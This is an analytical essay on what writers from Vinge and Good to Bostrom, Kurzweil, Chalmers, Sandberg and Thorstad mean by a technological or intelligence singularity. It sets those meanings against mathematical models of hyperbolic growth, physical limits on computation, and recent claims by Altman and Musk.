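Hutter expects software minds to be easy to copy and back up, so insiders could readily run such a test. They could restart a copy from years earlier, give it and a current mind the same problems and the same number of computing steps, and compare the results. In the uniformly accelerated world, the two would do equally well, apart from anything the current mind had learned since, because a uniform speed-up changes no decisions. This would mean that no intelligence explosion had occurred. If the current mind did far better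 in some other world, its intelligence would have risen even if outsiders saw only noise.

Outsiders could also detect an explosion from its effects, and Chalmers expects even an inward explosion to have some effects outside. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Outsiders would see what it had made, but couldn't tell from that alone whether it was more intelligent than those scientists or only faster.

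Tests and effects could therefore show that an intelligence explosion had happened, but not that intelligence had become infinite, because any finite set of results would also fit a very high but finite level of intelligence. The hypothetical examples in the table describe what would be true in each case rather than what anyone could prove.

| | Intelligence singularity | No intelligence singularity |
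|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | Each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, on a scale with no upper limit | World population follows the 1960 formula to infinity |
| **No singularity** | A machine matches AIXI in one step by using a process that no program can imitate | Machines reach a thousand times human ability, then stop improving |

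## How writers on the singularity have used the word

Few people who predict a singularity expect anything to become infinite, and some of the best-known explicitly rule it out. They agree less on whether the change will be in the intelligence of machines, the pace of technology or people's ability to predict what comes next.

### Vinge's opaque wall

According to Chalmers, Vinge first used the word in print in a 1983 opinion article and gave it its best-known form in an essay ten years later. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a web copy of that essay, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create minds more intelligent than people within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He suggested that a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up", people might connect themselves to computers so closely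 that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

He called this event a singularity because it would be a point "where our old models must be discarded". He was thinking partly of science fiction writers like himself, who had once set their wildest ideas millions of years in the future. Now, when they carefully worked out where technology was heading, they found that the future became unknowable quite soon, and felt "an opaque wall across the future".

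Vinge's singularity combines a limit to prediction with superhuman intelligence, which he considered essential. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a "glut of technical riches" that people would never properly absorb. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress of that kind.

Neither part requires anything to become infinite. A machine slightly more intelligent than every human would satisfy the first part. Vinge expected a runaway afterwards, with new minds creating still more intelligent ones in less and less time. He called this runaway "exponential", which would keep it finite, but he gave no figures for how quickly the time would shrink. Sandberg notes that a formula in which new technology shortens the doubling time can produce either a singularity or only acceleration, depending on its details.

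Vinge also can't have had test scores in mind. In 1993 he thought that someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, yet he put the singularity at least twelve years away.

### Three claims under one name

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, Moravec and Tipler, to comment on Vinge's idea. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the idea ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one point critically. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge replied, and a two-week public discussion by email followed.

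One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who separated three claims:

- **Verticality:** technology comes to advance extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates an intelligence greater than any human's.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the third proved false, we could say either that no singularity had happened or that one had happened and Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people didn't misunderstand one another.

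Bostrom wanted to leave Unpredictability out. It makes the very strong claim that knowledge of the future after a singularity is impossible, not just scarce. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't foresee the effects of their actions. Bostrom also thought it was probably false. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought that knowing its makers' values might make it possible to predict much of what it would do with the matter it reached.

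Verticality comes closest to Hutter's definition of a singularity, but Bostrom didn't think speed alone was enough. He imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. Progress would be very fast by present standards, but he would not call it a singularity, because people would still need years to design what the machines would build.

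Another commenter dismissed the infinity, arguing that a simple resistive term can remove any singularity and that the real world always has such a term. But resistance removes the singularity only if it grows quickly enough. If A grows at a rate of A², subtracting a resistance of A³/1,000 makes A level off at 1,000. Subtracting a resistance of A instead only delays the infinity. Starting from 2, A becomes infinite after 0.69 units of time, compared with 0.5 without resistance.

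Sandberg describes a 2007 model of cities that has this weaker kind of resistance. A city spends resources on upkeep in proportion to its size. If the resources it produces grow faster than its size, and it starts out large enough, it still reaches infinite size in the model. The researchers who built the model didn't believe that a real city would get there. They expected it to run short of resources and collapse unless innovations kept arriving at shorter and shorter intervals.

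### Kurzweil's nearly vertical curve

Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), he defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He expected technological growth to look "essentially vertical" before the middle of the century, but wrote that, strictly speaking, "the growth rates will still be finite".

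For Kurzweil, history would appear to break only to people who had not enhanced their own minds. He expected most of human intelligence to become artificial, so that enhanced people would keep up with the change. Hutter draws a similar distinction between insiders and outsiders, but his outsiders may see an infinite curve, while Kurzweil's see a very steep one.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and concluded that there would be about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800 years. His higher figure is roughly what we get by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Either way, progress would be about a thousand times as fast in 2100 as in 2000, and about a million times as fast in 2200, but it would not become infinite at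 any date.

An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so where it starts to look vertical depends on how we draw the graph. If we start the graph a century later and relabel the vertical axis, we get an identical picture. Kurzweil describes a "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but people in any century can draw a knee in their own lifetimes. A hyperbola, by contrast, becomes vertical on the same date however we draw the axis.

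Kurzweil read Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" as a description of this stretch of explosive growth. The exponential function does have an essential singularity in the mathematical sense, but at infinity, not at any calendar date.

He also thought the process was limited, because he estimated that the universe could support only about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second. He allowed one speculative exception, in which our descendants learn to create and colonise other universes and their intelligence eventually exceeds every finite level. That would be an intelligence singularity in Hutter's sense only if it happened by a fixed date.

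Kurzweil discussed infinite growth with Moravec and Vinge from 1999 to 2003. He treated a true mathematical singularity as a side issue. He saw little theoretical reason for knowledge, A, to grow at a rate proportional to a power of A greater than 1, but thought he could justify a rate proportional to A log A, under which knowledge stays finite at every date.

Kurzweil's example, which Sandberg quotes, was a computer network. Kurzweil thought the network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so a network of n users is worth n log n in total. Another common rule, Metcalfe's formula, makes it worth n². When a network grows from one million users to two million, each user's benefit rises by 5% on Kurzweil's rule and by 100% on Metcalfe's. If knowledge grew at a speed equal to the network's value, it would become infinite in finite time under Metcalfe's rule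 but not under Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil's other reason was that a finite world can't yield infinite knowledge. This is a good reason to doubt that any real quantity will reach infinity, but it gives little reason to prefer A log A. A quantity that grows that way also passes every finite limit, including 10⁹⁰, as does an ordinary exponential. A finite world rules out all of these curves in the long run, but it doesn't determine which one fits best until then.

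Sandberg found another weakness in a model that Kurzweil had published in 2001. In it, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of technology multiplied by the resources available for computing. Technology improves in proportion to knowledge, and the resources grow exponentially for reasons outside the model, so knowledge grows double exponentially. Sandberg saw no clear reason why greater knowledge shouldn't also increase the resources. If they grew in proportion to knowledge, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to its own square and become infinite in finite time. It would still do so if the resources grew only with the hundredth root of knowledge, since the growth rate would then be proportional to knowledge to the power of 1.01.

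### Three schools and three strengths

By 2007, writers were mixing these ideas so thoroughly that Yudkowsky (2007) complained of "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when inventions will arrive |
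| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything they will do |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, until progress reaches physical limits |

He assigned the first school to Kurzweil, the second to Vinge, and the third to Good and himself. The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who uses Moore's law to describe the computers of 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the second school, and that superhuman designers won't speed up the trend, which contradicts the third.

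The strong claim about prediction goes too far even in Yudkowsky's own example, the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as it does, but even a weak player can safely predict that it will beat them. Bostrom's forecast of a superintelligence spreading through space is likewise a prediction about an outcome.

None of the schools requires an infinity. The third school comes closest, since Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 1.1 more, the hundredth generation contains about 12,500 improvements for every one in the first. That number is finite, and if every generation takes the same time, growth is only exponential. Yudkowsky's 1996 halving series went to infinity, but in his account of the third school, superintelligence arrives before progress reaches physical limits.

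Chalmers divided the uses of the word by strength. In a loose sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable results. In a "very strict sense", it refers to a point where speed and intelligence both go to infinity. He called the sense between these two the core sense. It refers to an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite, and it is the only sense he used in his argument.

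He called the steps of that argument AI, AI+ and AI++. AI++ is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so the argument ends at a finite level of intelligence. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, although he thought the last step might take only years. An explosion in this sense could last longer than the first few decades of the Industrial Revolution.

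Chalmers also listed other people's forecasts, which were for different events. Besides Good's and Vinge's, he gave Yudkowsky's forecast of a singularity by 2021 and Kurzweil's of human-level AI by 2030. Yudkowsky, who later abandoned his forecast, was extending a series that ends in infinite speed. Kurzweil's date for the singularity itself is 2045, according to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety.

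Two years later, in his reply to the 26 commentaries, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a better one. He recalled first seeing the word on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. The idea that all of human history might "converge to a single point" had fascinated him then, and he was a little disappointed that it had disappeared from later discussions.

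Chalmers counted four commentators who wholeheartedly thought a singularity was likely: Hutter, Kurzweil, Tipler and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. They agree only because his definition doesn't require infinity. Tipler expects life to have infinitely many experiences before the universe ends. Kurzweil expects every measurable quantity to stay finite, apart from his speculation about other universes, and Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a strict singularity. If Chalmers had asked about his very strict sense of the word, he might have counted only Tipler.

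### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg had distinguished three kinds of singularity by 1998, and his 2010 survey lists nine. Every quantity can stay finite in eight of them: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and an inflexion point. The ninth is infinite progress, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible.

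Some of the eight don't require accelerating growth. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, one thing overtakes another while growing at a constant rate. Suppose human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale, while machines start at zero and gain two points a year. The machines draw level after fifty years and then pull ahead at the same pace. The change might still feel sudden, because people notice small differences in intelligence much more easily near their own level.

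If the singularity is an inflexion point, it is the moment when progress stops accelerating. This is almost the opposite of an infinity, because it requires a limit. If there are only a million useful facts to discover, discovery might speed up as each fact helps people find others, then slow down as the remaining facts get scarce. On the standard S-shaped curve, discovery is fastest when people know half a million facts.

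The same data can support both an inflexion point and continued acceleration. Theodore Modis collected lists of turning points in the history of the universe and of life, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the growth of complexity best. The present is about halfway along his curve, which implies that change will now slow down. Kurzweil replotted the data and concluded that the rate of such changes doubles every decade, which implies that change will keep speeding up. D. J. LePoire's S-shaped curve for physics has its midpoint in 1925, so science may have had its singularity a century ago.

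Hardly anyone believes in a singularity in the strict sense of infinite progress, but Sandberg gave that label to five groups of models in his survey, including Solomonoff's equations and Moravec's. Most people who wrote such equations took the infinity as a sign that something else would intervene.

Sandberg did not apply the label to at least one formula that also fits it. Gerald Hawkins proposed an equation for the dates of "mindsteps", fundamental changes in how people think, in which each interval is a quarter of the one before. It gives mindsteps in 1543, 1926, 2021, 2045 and 2051, and infinitely many more before the end of 2053. If anyone could count mindsteps, this would be a singularity in Hutter's sense. But Hawkins had only five data points, and deciding what counts as a mindstep leaves a lot of freedom to choose dates that fit.

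Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, repeated the list and said it was debatable whether dates from fitted curves are useful. He was most confident in the finding that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. That conclusion holds whether or not the growth ever reaches infinity.

### Naming a quantity and a pattern of growth

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) introduces a volume of essays on the subject, and the plural in its title is deliberate. An extract on the website Eden Study describes two scenarios. In one, software minds improve themselves in a runaway process. In the other, people enhance their own bodies and minds until they become a posthuman race that has conquered ageing and disease. Neither scenario requires anything infinite, and the second involves several human abilities rather than machine intelligence.

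In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes a general pattern from Eden and colleagues. In this pattern, a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows until machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control human destiny.

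"Accelerate" can refer to absolute or relative growth. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 in one year and from 2 to 4 in the next, its gain doubles but its percentage growth stays the same. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. Thorstad points out that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even if the quantity doubles every two years, it takes 20 years.

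Most authors have therefore assumed something faster, and Thorstad finds that hyperbolic growth is the most common choice. He cites a model from Bostrom's 2014 book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

In that model, the discontinuity would come before the infinity. Thorstad quotes two advocates whose minimum target is a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. If machines started at the human level, they would pass that target about three days before the curve became infinite. The hypothesis would still be true if growth stopped at that point.

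Hutter's definitions fit into most of these schemes only at the edges.

| Scheme | Where infinite change of an observable quantity falls | Where infinite intelligence falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's three claims | An extreme case of Verticality | An extreme case of Superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky's three schools | Outside all three | Outside all three |
| Chalmers's three senses | Outside all three, unless speed and intelligence are what become infinite | The very strict sense, if speed is infinite too |
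| Sandberg's nine meanings | Infinite progress | Infinite progress, with intelligence as the thing that progresses |
| Thorstad's pattern | Any observable quantity, with growth to infinity by a fixed date | Intelligence, with growth to infinity by a fixed date |

Thorstad's pattern allows for both, but unlike Hutter's definition, it requires a difference to human history. Xia's five bodies reach infinity in finite time without affecting human history, so they meet only Hutter's definition. Good's ultraintelligent machine could meet Thorstad's definition without meeting Hutter's, because it could change human history without anything reaching infinity in finite time.

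### A singularity in the past tense

Since 2025 the heads of leading AI companies have used the word for something that has already begun. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that existing systems were already smarter than people in many ways. Yet life had changed less than he would have expected. Robots weren't walking the streets, and people still died of disease.

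It is unclear what Altman meant by the event horizon. Fortune (2025) took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. In Vinge's school, a horizon is a point nobody can see past, but Altman claimed to be past it and went on to predict what AI would do for the world. Another possible reading comes from the physics of black holes. An astronaut who falls through the horizon of a large black hole may notice nothing unusual, but she can no longer turn back. That would fit a singularity that feels gentle. On any of these readings, Altman was describing the start of a process, and he did not claim that any quantity had become infinite.

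In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Altman's word "gentle". He wrote that Altman's essay tries to convince people that everything will be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". The two men disagree about whether the outcome will be good, and knowing the exact shape of the growth curve wouldn't settle that.

A year later, IT之家's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news article from 1 August, reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival AI companies, agreed that humanity had entered the age of the AI singularity. They could agree on this because neither had to specify what had changed or by how much.

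Musk went further in two posts on his social network X on 22 November 2026. In one, about Tesla's self-driving software, he claimed that the new version was 25 times safer and added "Welcome to the singularity", according to srmanuel (2026) in *Welcome to the Singularity*, a Free Republic forum post that reproduces a news item. The other, which Mark (2026) also records in *Elon Musk*, was a reply to the science presenter Liv Boeree: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity."

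The self-driving post refers to something measurable. If "25 times safer" means 25 times as many miles between crashes, the software has 96% fewer crashes per mile. The number of miles between crashes, like the mean time between failures, goes to infinity only when crashes stop completely, which would mean removing the last 4%. One large improvement also doesn't show whether the next will come sooner, as a singularity would require.

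The post about superintelligence is closer to Vinge's meaning, since Vinge treated the arrival of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event. Whether Musk is right depends on which tasks a machine must do better than people, which he did not specify. Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. By that standard "unequivocal" is too strong, because METR found that month that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The claim is easier to defend on a narrower test, such as mathematics or programming.

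Vinge predicted that the notion of a singularity would become commonplace before the event, and that the event might still come as a great surprise. The notion has become commonplace. However, a singularity in Hutter's sense can't have quietly begun, because before its date every value is finite and the curve may still level off.

### Whether to keep the word

Bostrom gave up the word sixteen years after he separated its three meanings. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) complained that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had taken on connotations of technological utopia, with a hint of religious prophecy. Most of this was irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead.

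AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, reports that researchers who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend no longer use the word "singularity" much. They are more likely to talk about a "takeoff", which is hard if superintelligence arrives suddenly and soft if it arrives gradually. "FOOM" is roughly another name for a hard takeoff. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, also dropped the word when it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

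These terms are better for most purposes because they direct attention to how fast machines improve and why. But they don't distinguish finite growth from infinite growth. According to AISafety.info, the researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff" that leads to hyperbolic growth. That takeoff would follow a curve with a mathematical singularity, whereas a hard takeoff could be a single jump to some finite level. Bostrom's book avoids the word "singularity", but its model of an intelligence explosion has a mathematical singularity at 18 months.

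Chalmers defended the name as "not altogether inappropriate". He accepted that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but argued that if both could rise to their physical limits, and human brains are nowhere near those limits, the result would be similar enough to a singularity. The degree of similarity depends on how far away the limits are. According to Sandberg, a system one metre in size with a mass of one kilogram can store at most about 10⁴³ bits. A laptop with a terabyte of storage would have to double its capacity about a hundred times to reach that limit, and growth could resemble the approach to infinity through nearly all of those doublings.

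Supporters of the word can also appeal to its use in physics. Kurzweil points out that quantum mechanics doesn't allow infinite density at the centre of a black hole, yet physicists still call the centre a singularity. Sandberg adds that the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity mark where those theories stop applying. Similarly, a singularity in a growth model probably marks a change to another kind of growth.

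This is a good defence of the word for models that do reach infinity. The 1960 population formula was wrong about 2026, but its singularity correctly implied that population had to stop following the formula before then. The defence doesn't apply to Kurzweil's own forecast, because his exponential curves give a finite answer for every date, and so nothing in the mathematics implies that the trend must change.

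Writers who keep using the word "singularity" can prevent most of the confusion by naming a quantity, a pattern of growth and a date, as von Foerster and his colleagues did. Their forecast was precise enough for anyone to check on 13 November 2026. Nine days later Musk announced that the singularity had arrived, a claim nobody can check in the same way.

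## What the definitions mean when nothing becomes infinite

A critic could accept that both of Hutter's definitions are clear and still call them useless because they describe things that never happen. People can only reach a finite amount of matter, energy and space, so the number of people, dollars or computers can never become infinite.

### How much a kilogram can compute

Energy limits a computer's speed. In each logical operation, a bit has to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from its old one. *Quantum Foam and Quantum Gravity Phenomenology* derives the minimum time for this from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. If the state's energy has a spread of ΔE, the change takes at least

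πħ/(2ΔE),

where ħ is Planck's constant, h, divided by 2π. More energy therefore allows more speed, and the most energy a mass m can supply is mc². For one kilogram, that is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or as much as 21 million tonnes of TNT release.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015) repeats his figures. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar speed limit, and the physicist Jacob Bekenstein had found a limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold.

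| Limit for one kilogram | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed, from Bremermann's formula c²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second |
| Speed, from Lloyd's calculation | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second |
| Memory of Lloyd's one-litre computer | about 10³¹ bits |
| Memory of a system one metre in size, from Bekenstein's bound | about 10⁴³ bits |

The two speeds differ by a factor of four because Lloyd's minimum time for a step is a quarter of Bremermann's. Lloyd's memory limit is much lower than Bekenstein's because thermodynamics restricts storage more tightly in practice. Gravity may lower the speed limits further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* finds a limit a thousand times stricter than Lloyd's for a parallel computer and a billion times stricter for a serial one.

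Nobody knows how to build anything like the ultimate laptop, which would have to convert its whole mass into energy to reach full speed. But Lloyd warns against dismissing such limits as unattainable, because working quantum computers have already reached some of them in a restricted setting.

Using more matter raises the total, but only as fast as anyone can reach that matter. The reachable volume grows at most as the cube of time. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, it grows by about 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Any steady exponential growth eventually overtakes it. Ord calls growth beyond the solar system "slow and cubic", and points out that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy.

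If each kilogram of matter has a top computing speed and the number of kilograms is finite, total computing power is finite on every date, so a speed singularity is impossible. An intelligence singularity defined by ranking is impossible too, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

The objection is weaker for quantities that don't depend on matter in this way. A system's mean time between failures could in principle become infinite if the system stopped failing. Sandberg thinks it is less obvious that knowledge, culture or "pure value" has an upper limit. He accepts that physics rules out storing infinite information. But even if there are only finitely many useful facts to discover, other kinds of value might still grow after people had found them all.

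### The halving series against Lloyd's limit

A laptop did about 10¹⁰ operations a second around the year 2000, according to *Clocks, computers, black holes, spacetime foam, and holographic principle*. Lloyd's limit is about 135 doublings above that. Reaching it would take 271 years at a constant two years per doubling, but just under four years on the halving series that Yudkowsky popularised.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards, compared with the start |
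|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 5th | 46 days | 32 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 15th | 64 minutes | about 33,000 times |
| 21st | 1 minute | about 2.1 million times |
| 27th | 0.94 seconds | about 134 million times |
| 135th | 3 × 10⁻³³ seconds | about 4 × 10⁴⁰ times |

By the 27th doubling, researchers would have to design, build and start using a new generation of computers in under a second, but speed would still be 108 doublings short of Lloyd's limit. During the 135th doubling, which would reach that limit, light would travel less than a billionth of the width of a proton. Some minimum generation time would therefore stop the halving long before Lloyd's limit mattered.

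Suppose that doublings halve in length until they reach a minimum and then stay there.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed when the halving stops | Time to Lloyd's limit |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | – | 4 years |
| One week | 128 times | 6.4 years |
| One month | 32 times | 14.7 years |
| Three months | 16 times | 36.6 years |

Any minimum removes the singularity. But with a minimum of one week, computers would still reach the highest speed that physics allows within two and a half years of the date when their speed would otherwise have become infinite. Proving that a curve stays finite therefore does little to establish how high it will go or how soon.

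The exact physical limit matters less than the minimum generation time. Gravity might lower the limit by a factor of a billion, but that would remove only 30 of the 135 doublings. These figures are not forecasts, because they all assume that researchers can keep finding ways to double the speed.

### Where a model stops applying

Few people who work with singular models expect the infinity to happen. Johansen and Sornette write that singularities don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Their example is Euler's disk, a coin spinning on a table. Its motion speeds up as it settles, and in the ideal equations it completes infinitely many rotations before coming to rest at a definite time. In reality, air drag and contact with the table halt the acceleration, and the coin stops abruptly. The equations correctly predict that the motion speeds up and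 then ends, but not what happens in the last instant.

Johansen and Sornette apply the same reasoning to the slowdown in population growth, which began about 80 years before their predicted singularity. That is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so on this measure population followed the curve almost to the end. The curve looks less successful if we count doublings instead of years, because population had doubled fewer than four times between the year 0 and the slowdown, and the curve predicted infinitely many more doublings before the singularity.

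An intelligence explosion could have the opposite pattern. Ord suggests that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capability, if the eventual limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. The hyperbola would then be a successful model, provided it predicted capability over that range much better than an equally simple alternative and explained why growth was so fast.

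A small change to a model can remove its singularity while leaving most of its description of the past intact. Sandberg describes how Sergey Kapitza kept the assumption that population growth depends on the square of population, but added a limit on how fast people can reproduce. The modified curve never becomes infinite and has its inflexion point around 2000. Sandberg sees no reason why a simple model of a complicated process should hold forever, and would judge it mainly by how well it fits the past and present.

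That is a fair standard, but it makes singular models harder to refute. If a model's supporters can respond to slowing growth by saying that the model no longer applies, they should say beforehand where they expect it to stop applying. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) takes a step toward this. It defines an AI singularity as capability becoming infinite in finite time, then uses records of electrical power, bandwidth and benchmark scores to test for concrete limits that would prevent it. Such limits are likely to matter much sooner than Lloyd's.

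### Ceilings on capability and ceilings on growth

A limit can restrict how high a quantity goes or how fast it grows. If A is capability, Ord distinguishes three cases.

| What has a ceiling | What A eventually does |
|---|---|
| A itself | Levels off |
| The amount A gains each year | Grows along a straight line |
| The percentage A gains each year | Grows exponentially |

Only the first kind of ceiling stops growth. The others remove a singularity but let capability rise without limit.

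A ceiling on A could come from the limits of intelligence itself or from practical limits reached much sooner. The best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best use of that chip. Training data might lack information about some subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words. Growth could also stall because a system becomes too large or complicated to improve.

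Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to cap percentage growth. Some ways of improving AI take decades, such as inventing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet light that prints today's most advanced chips. Improving the methods for a model's initial training takes months. An AI agent might redesign its scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of the system, so those gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

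If the generation time reaches a minimum while each round still multiplies capability by a fixed factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. In the following example, capability doubles every round, up to a ceiling of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times the starting level. The first round lasts a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before until rounds reach a minimum of one month.

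| Phase | Cause | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | People do all the research | One doubling a year |
| Super-exponential growth | AI does more of the research, so rounds get shorter | 24 doublings in 9.2 years |
| Faster exponential growth | Rounds have reached their minimum length | Most of the next 26 doublings, at about one a month |
| Plateau | Capability approaches its ceiling | Growth slows and stops near 10¹⁵ times the starting level |

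Without the minimum and the ceiling, capability would become infinite ten years after the rounds began to shorten. In the example, capability at that date is about nine billion times its starting level and is doubling every month. A singular model would have predicted capability well during the second phase but badly after that.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Ord's phases assume that self-improvement makes a lot of progress before it slows. Thorstad doubts this. He argues that growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so its advocates must provide correspondingly strong evidence. He doesn't argue that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 draft and "undersupported" in the published version.

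His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove it.

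Thorstad uses the figures for Moore's law against Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion. In that model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom assumed that effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The growth rate is then proportional to I², which gives a hyperbola. Bostrom supported the second assumption by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant.

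The correction is right, but it makes less difference than it seems. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced between 21 and 22 doublings from 1971 to 2014, so each needed about 14% more research than the one before. If machines did all the research and worked twice as fast after every doubling, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, instead of half as long. Their speed would then become infinite after 4.7 years instead of four. In Bostrom's equation, the exponent falls from 2 to about 1.8, which is still well above 1. Davidson and colleagues find that automating research also makes progress in one field more helpful to research in others.

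Thorstad's stronger objection to Bostrom is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. He thinks chess ratings and other measures show that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in hardware, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow even faster.

This objection matters most when nothing becomes infinite. If hardware performance became infinite, its logarithm would too. But if performance improves 10⁴⁰-fold and then stops at Lloyd's limit, a scale that adds one point per doubling rises by only about 133 points. That gain could be enormous or modest, depending on what each point is worth.

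Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said nobody had yet done so. METR's time horizons, first published the following year, are a good candidate, but they cover a narrow range of work and could look linear on another scale.

His argument about bottlenecks holds up better. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. A generation time of two years could then fall no lower than 2.4 months, a minimum of the kind Ord describes. Thorstad presents this as a reason to expect self-improvement to slow. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into every year without changing the shape of the curve.

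Other replies to the sceptics also defend a weaker claim. The philosopher Kirk-Giannini (2025) thinks there are more good arguments for the singularity hypothesis than many of his colleagues assume. In a forum post, *rebooting the singularity*, he introduces a paper with Tom Davidson in which they separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable", but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

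Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend strong growth, for which the evidence is less clear. A commenter on the post objected that running two copies of an AI isn't like hiring two researchers, because the copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that kept hiring more people would eventually have to accept less able ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

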